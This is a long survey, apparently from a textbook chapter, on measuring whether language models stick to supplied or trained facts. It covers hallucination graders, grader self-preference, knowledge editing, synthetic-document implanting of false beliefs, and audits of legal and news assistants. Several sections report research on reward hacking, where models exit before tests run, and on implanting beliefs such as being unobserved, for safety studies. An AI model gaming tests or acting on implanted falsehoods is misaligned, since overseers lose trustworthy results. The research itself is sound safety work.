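Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from hard cases. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's first leaderboard and kept passages where automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked up 660 summaries of 66 passages.

They sorted unsupported text into three categories:

- *Unwanted* text contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor true.
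- *Benign* text isn't in the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports it, and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* text is a hallucination to some readers and not to others.

The chatbot's advice to bring an insurance card would probably be classed as benign. A model's results depend heavily on which categories count. When only unwanted text counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models, with 49% of its summaries affected. When all three categories counted, 84% were affected and it tied for seventh.

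The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most of the others were between 50% and 57%. Bao and colleagues chose passages where detectors struggled, so these near-chance scores don't show how accurate detectors are in general. The scoring also treats benign additions as acceptable, so a detector that flags everything absent from the passage loses points.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* ran a wider comparison, which left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases and added three other datasets of summaries. The table shows some of the balanced accuracies when each grader judged a whole summary at once. The prompted models used instructions from FACTS Grounding.

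| Grader | Kind | FaithBench | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | Classifier | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion | Classifier | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Prompted model | 60.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Prompted model | 68.8% | 75.0% |

HHEM is at a disadvantage on FaithBench because it was one of the detectors used to pick the passages. On average, the large prompted models did best, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier came close and easily beat a prompted model of similar size. All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

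### Giving the grader annotated examples

The same researchers built a grader called FaithJudge, which uses human judgments of other responses to the same source. To grade one of the ten summaries of a FaithBench article, it receives the other nine with the annotators' marks and notes. These show which details models tend to get wrong in that article and what people counted as an error.

FaithJudge raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. It caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful summaries, so it still reports too few errors. With more examples, it caught more hallucinations but raised slightly more false alarms. Benign hallucinations remained a problem, and it flagged 34 of the 84 summaries that contained them.

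The method also raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4% on questions about documents, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Its ranking of the ten FaithBench models differed from the human ranking in the order of 6 of the 45 pairs, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard.

The drawback is that people must first annotate several responses to every source. That is impractical when new documents keep arriving, but a clinic with a single fact sheet could annotate a few dozen of its chatbot's responses and reuse them as examples until the sheet changes.

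### When people disagree

Human labels aren't perfectly reliable either. Bao and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked independently, alpha was as low as 0 in some batches, even though most of them were specialists.

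Some apparent grader errors are mistakes in the labels used to test the grader. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used models to search fact-checking datasets for ambiguous or mislabeled items and flagged 344 of 1,749 for human review. *DeepFact* (2026) found that as automatic fact-checkers improve, their remaining disagreements with human labels come mostly from noisy labels and ambiguous claims. It attributed 32 of the 36 disagreements in one group to the labels.

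That result probably overstates the fact-checkers' accuracy somewhat. Re-examining only the disagreements can turn a fact-checker's apparent errors into successes, but it misses cases where the fact-checker and the original annotator made the same mistake. A fairer check would also re-examine a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

### Errors in splitting a response into claims

Graders that score claim by claim can make mistakes before they check anything. A language model usually splits the response into claims, and if it draws on learned knowledge, it may write down a claim that the response never made. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that the clinic vaccinates children from the age of five. If the model changes this to six months when it writes down the claim, the grader will record a contradiction that isn't in the response. The model could also hide a real error by replacing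 the chatbot's wrong number with the right one.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tested how often a model overrides a text when splitting it into separate claims. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model split 176 biographies of well-known people, each with one year deliberately changed. When told to correct any facts it knew to be wrong, the model overrode the text in 4.3% of its claims. That figure is low because most claims don't mention the altered year. Of the 170 claims that gave either the original or the altered year, 108 gave the original.

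Under five other prompts, including one modeled on FActScore's, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%. These figures are upper bounds, because when Yen checked the 13 claims flagged under a neutral prompt and the FActScore-style one, only one under each prompt was a possible override of a famous date.

 The rest were mostly garbled fragments, such as "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", which come from cutting a sentence in the wrong place.

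This kind of error looks rare when the instructions don't encourage it, but Yen tested only one small model and didn't measure the effect on final scores. A simple safeguard is to tell the splitter to use only the text, and then to check that each claim follows from the response.

### Do graders favor their own responses?

The original FACTS Grounding graders slightly favored their own responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria prevent this. Twelve models graded their own and one another's responses on criteria that software can check, such as whether a response contains commas. The researchers then compared how often each grader wrongly marked a failed criterion as passed in its own responses and in those of unrelated models.

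On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 graders were more lenient with their own answers, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. The effect was stronger on programming tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from other models, but only 3% of its verdicts were wrong, so the ratio compares rare events. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and it affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

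In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for many such findings, which is that a model that gets a question wrong may also be unsure how to grade answers to it. They reproduced four earlier studies in which graders chose between two answers, and replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Graders often favored that answer too. This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

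The two studies don't directly conflict, because Pombal and colleagues mainly had graders judge one response at a time. Using a grader from another family is still a sensible precaution, because a grader that misreads a document in the same way as the tested model will pass the misreading, whether or not it is biased toward its own output.

However, a grader's general strictness can matter more than self-preference. When three models used FaithJudge's method on the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini flagged 52, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 and Gemini itself flagged 31. Gemini also flagged only 29 of o3-mini's responses, which suggests that it is a lenient grader in general rather than one that favors its own responses.

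### Reporting the uncertainty

Researchers often show that a grader agrees well with people, and then analyze its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this practice produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because such a grader adds little random noise, so even a slight, consistent bias toward one system looks statistically significant.

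Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the grader's bias and subtract it. Suppose a grader passes 80% of 1,000 chatbot responses. People label a random sample of 100 and pass 85, while the grader passes 78 of the same 100. The grader was 7 points too strict on that sample, so the simplest version of the method estimates the true pass rate as 87%. A refined version relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor. Arawjo's software, evalstats, calculates confidence intervals for these estimates but requires at least 15 human labels, which is a bare minimum.

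Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for each model tested. The older correction requires less labeling because it can reuse labels across models, but it fails if the grader's error rates differ between them. In Fiedler's biology example, prediction-powered inference at least correctly showed Gemma ahead, though it estimated the lead at 15 points when the true lead was about 5.

Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone than to use a grader. Lee and colleagues compared their corrected estimates with estimates made by using the same number of human labels directly on the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, human labels alone were more precise than any of the seven graders they tried. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to help. The FACTS graders are not accurate enough to help. If people labeled 320 responses from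 one model and passed 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, compared with about 19 for the corrected score from Flash.

### What a sound validation contains

The labeled responses should come from the model under test and cover the questions its users ask, because a grader's error rates can vary with the model and the questions. At least two people should label each response independently, using a written rule for harmless additions, and the report should state how closely they agreed before any discussion. The tester should settle the grading prompt beforehand on separate responses. Otherwise, the validation partly measures how well the prompt fits the labeled responses.

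The report should then give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, separately for each model in a comparison. It should also state whether the published score is raw or corrected for the grader's errors, and the score's confidence interval should account for those errors. Fiedler adds that if the grader turns out to be poor, researchers should weaken the claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favorable result.

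The hardest part is finding enough bad responses. Measuring a specificity of around 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 bad responses. If the clinic's chatbot fails 2% of the time, people would have to read about 7,000 random responses to find that many. Planting errors in good responses is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

If the clinic only wants to know its own chatbot's failure rate, it can avoid the problem by having people check every response the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes. In the earlier example, the grader failed 67 of 1,000 responses, and people would find that 18 of those were actually bad. If they also read 200 of the 933 that passed and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of the passed responses, or 14, were bad. The chatbot's failure rate would then be between about 1.8% and 3.2%,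 and people would have read 267 responses instead of 1,000.

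## Tests of facts the model must hold from training

Suppose the clinic trains its chatbot on the five facts and stops putting the sheet in the prompt. The tester still judges responses against the sheet, but the model now has to answer from memory. If it gives a wrong price, the tester can't tell from that response alone whether the model never learned the new price or learned it but failed to recall it when the question was worded that way.

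### Early tests against a chosen body of text

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced *FACTOR*, which turns any collection of factual texts into a test. It takes a sentence from a document and has a language model write three altered versions that each contradict the original. For example, a Wikipedia article reports that a judge "became" Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu. In one altered version, the judge "declined the position".

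The tested model doesn't answer a question. It reads the text before the sentence, and the tester calculates how probable it finds each version *c*:

score(*c*) = (1/*L*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given everything before it)

*L* is the number of tokens in the version, so longer sentences aren't penalized. The model passes if the true version gets the highest score, and guessing would pass 25% of the time. The best results were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on answers to questions written by experts, from models with 20 to 66 billion parameters.

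None of the models had trained on these texts, and the news articles were newer than the models' training data. A pass can therefore only mean that the true sentence sounded more plausible. The researchers suspect that scores were highest on news because the start of an article reveals more about what follows.

Recognizing a fact is also easier than producing it. The researchers had OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model, continue some of the texts from just before the altered words, and set aside continuations that didn't touch on the fact. The model wrote the true fact in only 46.6% of the remaining cases where it had ranked the true sentence above the altered one, and in 4.6% of those where it had ranked the altered sentence higher.

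*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) uses the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the fact set. Of the 20,871 claims collected, such as "Scribbling on bank notes make them invalid", fact-checkers had judged 12,515 false and 1,710 true. The main test leaves out the rest, which had mixed or unclear verdicts. The prompt gives the date and country of the fact-check and asks for a one-word answer on whether the claim is true.

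A model that rejected every claim would be right 88% of the time, so Bashlovkina and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which would give that model 0.5. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 0.51 because it rejected nearly every claim. Two larger versions scored 0.72 and 0.80. The test requires a yes or no even when the model has no basis for an answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a later comparison of models as fact-checkers, allows "no verdict" as a third answer.

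Both 2023 tests are now mainly of historical interest. They measure how well an existing model's learned knowledge happens to match a fact set, but not whether training on a particular fact worked. To test that, researchers deliberately change a fact and check whether the model's answers reflect the change, much as testers do with counterfactual facts in a prompt.

### Changing one fact and following its consequences

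*Knowledge editing* changes a fact a model has learned by adjusting the parameters that seem to store it, without retraining the whole model. The obvious check is to ask the edited model for the new fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) also uses multi-hop questions to test whether the model's answers reflect the fact's consequences.

An editor might change one fact in a model whose training data ended while Boris Johnson was the British prime minister, replacing Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the holder of the office.

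| Question | Correct answer before the edit | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is Rishi Sunak married to? | Akshata Murty | Akshata Murty |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |

The edit changes only the first row, but the third answer must change too. A model that names Sunak and then says "Carrie Johnson" has learned the new sentence but has not updated the facts that depend on it.

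Edited models mostly fail in this way. They could repeat up to 96% of the new facts, but editing the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with a method called MEMIT lowered its accuracy on multi-hop questions from 40.5% to 7.0%. The scoring is lenient, because a model gets credit for a question if it answers any one of three wordings correctly.

Some of the questions are faulty. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain in 2,830 of the 9,171 counterfactual cases. One case is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every wording asks about Mohler's own religion. A model could be marked right before an edit to the employer and wrong after it for the same answer. If GPT-J did equally well on faulty and sound questions before editing, the faulty ones could explain at most about 12 of the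 33 points it lost.

Zhong and colleagues also found that cases interfere with one another. If a tester applies the edits for all 3,000 cases in a popular subset at once, 998 of the expected answers are made wrong by another case's edit. If the tester applies the edits for only 100 cases, they make the expected answers wrong for 2,013 of the unedited cases. Many studies never ran the unedited cases, so this didn't distort their scores, but they also couldn't tell whether an edit had damaged other facts. The problem disappears when the tester applies one case at a time.

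A low multi-hop score doesn't show which step failed, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) measures accuracy separately on the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question. If the model correctly answers that Sunak is the prime minister and that Murty is Sunak's wife, but still answers "Carrie Johnson" when asked who the prime minister's wife is, it has failed to combine the two facts.

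Ordinary training has a similar weakness. In experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* found that models struggled to use newly trained facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. Numbers were harder to retain than categories, which is a problem for a clinic whose sheet is mostly prices, ages and opening hours.

*MQuAKE* proposes a remedy called MeLLo, which avoids the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. MeLLo stores the new facts outside the model, splits a question into steps, and checks the answer to each step against the stored facts. This method is close to retrieval-augmented generation, and a tester can assess it like any other system that reads its facts.

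### Training on synthetic documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* does the opposite and trains the fact into the model as thoroughly as possible. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary web text.

Much of this work comes from AI safety research, where a researcher might want to know, for example, what a model would do if it were convinced that nobody was testing it. *Social Priors* (2026) divides the beliefs that researchers implant in models into three kinds: facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (such as how its developers train it), and claims about how AI systems behave.

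The most thorough tests are those of Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by how hard they should be to accept:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
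- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

For each fact, they first wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. A model then used these paragraphs to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes brought up the fact in answers to barely related questions. A clinic's chatbot with this problem would make irrelevant remarks about flu shots.

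The models usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. They needed more documents, and more varied ones, to adopt egregious facts. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50% on open questions.

### Three ways to test an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues aim to measure *belief depth*, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They compare training on synthetic documents with direct editing and with the most convincing of 20 prompts written to persuade the model of the fact.

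*Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. One of the egregious facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompt and the synthetic documents did well on such tasks, but less well when practical tasks like coding involved egregious facts. Editing did badly, often changing one aspect of the story and leaving the rest alone.

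Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when questions asked for the fact directly, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Direct questions alone would not have shown this difference. A clinic that only asks its chatbot "What does a flu shot cost?" could miss a similar problem.

*Robustness* is whether the model still holds the fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted and edited models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to it, and some tried to persuade the other model. Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference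 in a test on Qwen3-32B.

Egregiously false facts were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so whether the model "believes" the law depends on the test.

The third test uses the model's *internal representations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a statement. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the statement is true. Researchers train it on ordinary true and false statements, then apply it to the implanted fact. With either the prompt or the synthetic documents, the probe classified most false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.

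A stricter version trains the probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements and tests it on a fact it hasn't seen. In a smaller Llama model with 20 false facts, this probe caught most of them but missed all the facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model had the least existing knowledge to overwrite for these facts. Slocum and colleagues point out that detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may pick up on quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

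The researchers excluded ambiguous responses and refusals from the scoring. On open questions about events after the training data ended, the trained models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%. Excluding both kinds of response is reasonable for measuring belief but too lenient for measuring adherence, because a chatbot that declines to state a fact it was trained on has over-abstained.

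### Belief or playing along

A model can pass many of these tests without believing the fact being tested. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) includes the instruction "Pretend that the following false fact is true", a capable model will choose the false option in a quiz and explain the false fact when asked. These answers don't show that its beliefs have changed, so if the prompted model scores as well as a model trained on 40,000 documents, the test is detecting compliance.

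On this view, putting a false fact in the prompt serves more as a check on the measures than as a rival method. If a model prompted this way does well on a measure, that measure gives false positives. Even when the prompt states an implausible fact flatly, without the word "pretend", the model may take it as a cue to role-play.

Slocum and colleagues ran this check. The "pretend" prompt scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that set the false fact against the true one. It scored poorly when they also told the model to scrutinize its reasoning, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to the false fact. This is decent evidence that training does more than make a model pretend, but the evidence comes only from the robustness tests. A persuasive prompt also passed the generality tests and the standard probe, so those results don't support the conclusion.

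Even the robustness result has another possible explanation. A model told to pretend and then told to think critically has received conflicting instructions, and it may drop the pretense just because it is following the newer one, whereas a model trained on documents has no instruction to drop. A harder test would implant a false fact that is harmful to act on, such as that a poison is safe, and check whether the model recommends the poison. That test isn't decisive either, because models sometimes give harmful answers while role-playing.

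In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters. Some of the characters' beliefs are now outdated. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. The model took on the identities almost perfectly (98.4%), but it defended the outdated beliefs only 14.2% of the time when challenged. On a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the score for these beliefs rose by 0.05.

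More elaborate character training raised the defense rate to 62.3% but the probe score by only 0.12. So a model can come to defend a claim much more often without its internal representation changing much. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting a character barely changed the probe score, whereas the prompts in *Believe It or Not* changed it a lot. This may be because those prompts contained arguments for one specific fact, while a character prompt only describes a person.

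### A belief that passed the tests and still failed

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Models sometimes learn to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run, and this can make them behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case prevents the wider bad behavior. The researchers tried to prevent it in advance with about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

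The model passed the tests for the implanted belief: it described cheating favorably, kept to this view under adversarial prompts and in debate, and approved of its own cheating more than before. But after training on tasks that reward cheating, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Models that got the reassurance in the prompt scored about as well as those that never learned to cheat.

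This is the strongest evidence that current belief tests miss something, but it comes from a special case. The documents taught an attitude more than a fact, and they had to break a link the model had already formed between cheating and bad behavior. When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new link, between cheating and certain ethical views, the link carried through later training as intended. Teaching a model a clinic's price list is closer to creating a new link than to breaking an old one.

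Implanting falsehoods may also affect other facts the model holds. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that a simple probe separated true statements from false ones less cleanly after such training.

### When compliance is enough

The clinic needs a chatbot that tells every patient under 65 that a flu shot costs $30 and works out from this that two shots cost $60. If the chatbot does this reliably, it adheres to the sheet, even if it is only "pretending" to believe the price. A fact set is more or less an instruction to answer as if a list of statements were true.

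Safety researchers may want to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. They learn little by having it role-play that situation, because it may act differently when it believes the situation is real.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show how much the two standards differ. They wanted a single model that would believe *any* fact placed in a marked part of the prompt, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document after a prompt that stated its fact. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

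The 0.09 does not measure adherence, because a response fails if it mentions the prompt as its source, even in the model's private reasoning. When the original model went along with a supplied fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, so most of those responses failed. "According to the clinic's information, a flu shot costs $30" would count as a failure of belief. For the clinic it is a perfect response, and arguably better than a bare "$30", because the patient can see where the price came from.

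Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. They acknowledge that training against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. As a separate check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on that fact alone.

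Deep belief in a supplied fact can even make a model adhere less closely to the fact set. In one of their examples, the trained model invented authorities to support the supplied fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. Those authorities count as additions to the fact set. A model that defends an implanted price in a debate may also be slow to accept a new price when the clinic changes it.

Some of the belief tests are still useful here. A patient may say, "Are you sure? My doctor vaccinates babies", and the chatbot should keep to the clinic's minimum age of five without claiming that younger children can't have the vaccine anywhere. If the facts are trained in, the clinic can ask about each one directly, ask a question whose answer depends on it, and ask again after a challenge like this. Asking the same questions before training shows which answers the training changed, and asking about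 other subjects shows whether it made those answers worse. The clinic can skip the probes unless it needs to know what the model believes.

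## Audits of deployed products

A patient who uses the clinic's chatbot is using a finished product, which combines a model, a search system and the developer's instructions, and which the supplier may change from week to week. In an *audit*, testers ask the deployed product questions and check its responses. They can't choose which documents the model receives, and often they can't see them. Most audits therefore measure factuality, and learning anything about adherence from them takes extra work.

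### Legal research tools

Legal publishers sell chatbots that search their collections of cases and statutes and answer from what they find. LexisNexis advertised its tool, Lexis+ AI, as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without any documents.

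"Hallucination-Free?" tested AI legal research tools on 202 questions that the researchers wrote or collected. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They pasted each question into the products by hand in spring 2024. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

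The researchers graded each response themselves, using their legal expertise. They first marked a response *incorrect* if it contained any false information. If it was correct, they then checked its citations. They called it *misgrounded* if it cited a source that didn't support its claim or didn't apply, and *ungrounded* if it gave no source for its key claims.

Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and "yes" without a citation is ungrounded. Magesh and colleagues count incorrect and misgrounded responses as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded responses as incomplete. A fourth evaluator, who saw only the written criteria, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

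The last column of the table is the hallucination rate after leaving out incomplete responses, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

With 202 questions, these hallucination rates could be off by five or six percentage points in either direction by chance. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe in the fourth column, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did give an answer with sources, the answer was wrong almost half the time. It searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves.

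All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so searching for documents helped. Westlaw's hallucination rate was high partly because its responses were longer, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

The publishers' advertising used a much narrower definition of hallucination. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case with a real citation, but someone else wrote the opinion. This response counts as "hallucination-free" if the term means only that the link leads to an actual document.

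These rates are not adherence rates, because Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a lawyer's sense, which requires the cited source to be good law for the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong state, they call the response misgrounded even if the model summarizes the case accurately. The same response would pass under Rashkin and colleagues' standard.

### Telling a bad search from a bad reading

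Suppose a 40-year-old asks the clinic's chatbot what a flu shot costs. The sheet lists $30, but the chatbot's search collection also includes an old poster that lists $25. Whether the chatbot gives the right price or the wrong one, either the search or the model could be responsible.

| Text the search returned | Price in the response | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sheet ($30) | $25 | The model didn't follow the sheet |
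| The poster ($25) | $25 | The search returned the wrong document |
| The poster ($25) | $30 | The search failed, and the model got the price from somewhere else |
| Nothing about prices | $30 | The search failed, and the model should have abstained |

Only the second response follows the text the model received, but an auditor who checked only the price would fail the first two responses and pass the last two.

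To distinguish failed searches from failures to follow the retrieved text, an auditor has to compare the response with both that text and the truth. Auditors can do this roughly for the legal tools, because those tools list the documents they retrieved. For example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about moral *turpitude*, an unrelated legal term. The search had failed, so following the retrieved source more closely would not have corrected the answer.

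Westlaw's tool cited a relevant passage from a case about the online game *Second Life* but misrepresented it. According to the response, the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. The passage actually describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

The researchers sorted all the hallucinations by cause in this way. Multiplying each cause's share by a tool's hallucination rate gives a rough estimate of how often that cause affected the tool's responses.

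| Contributing cause, as a share of all responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Source didn't legally apply | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Error of reasoning or basic fact | 5% | 20% | 8% |

Westlaw's search seems to have failed about as often as the other products' search did. Nearly all of its extra hallucinations involve reasoning errors, which include misreadings like the one about *Second Life*, so a better search engine would hardly improve the product.

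The categories overlap, so the columns don't add up to the hallucination rates. The middle row is also ambiguous, because the tools show which documents they retrieved but not which passages the model received. For example, when asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt may have left out that the case came from tax court, or the model may have ignored that detail.

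Learned knowledge may explain some of the misreadings. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss that reversal, and one mentions it in the title. The model had probably seen far more text from the decades when the standard applied. If so, this is a real-life version of the conflicts that testers create with counterfactual facts. Outside auditors can't confirm this explanation, because only the company can change the articles and ask again.

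The clinic can diagnose failures more easily in its own chatbot. It can log the exact passages the model receives, and when a response fails, it can paste the right passage into the prompt and repeat the question several times. If the chatbot then answers correctly every time, the search probably caused the failure.

### How assistants represent the news

The largest audit of general assistants is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 responses on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

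beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45% of responses had at least one significant issue of any kind, and 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information.

Much of the difference comes from sourcing. Tech Brew (2025) gives each assistant's rate of significant issues and its rate of sourcing issues. The last column here subtracts the second rate from the first. If every sourcing issue counted as significant, the result is the share of responses with a significant issue but no sourcing issue.

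| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue | Other issues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall, but almost all of its failures involved sourcing, a category that includes responses with no sources at all. The 76% is therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini got the news wrong. The last column doesn't show that Gemini was the most accurate, though, because many of the responses with sourcing issues may have had other problems.

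Only some of these sourcing issues are adherence failures. An assistant that attributes a claim to a BBC article that doesn't contain it has misrepresented its source. If it summarizes the article correctly but gives no link, it has followed the source, though the reader can't check the summary. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study has separate entries for invented sources or links, sources that are hard to access, unverifiable claims about sourcing, and credit given to the wrong outlet for syndicated material. A breakdown by those entries would measure adherence much better than a single sourcing rate.

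The cause of an accuracy error is similarly unclear. Perplexity wrongly described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it. The product may have found an incorrect page or misread a correct one.

The graders also had a stake in the results. The foreword to the EBU and BBC report calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content, and a high error rate strengthens that case. Still, journalists are well qualified to judge whether a response misrepresents a news story, and the broadcasters' interests don't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the other three assistants.

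The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded responses to 100 questions in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of them. The drop from 51% to 45% is not a measure of improvement, because the second study added other countries, languages and graders. The BBC's own results improved somewhat between the two rounds, but error rates stayed high.

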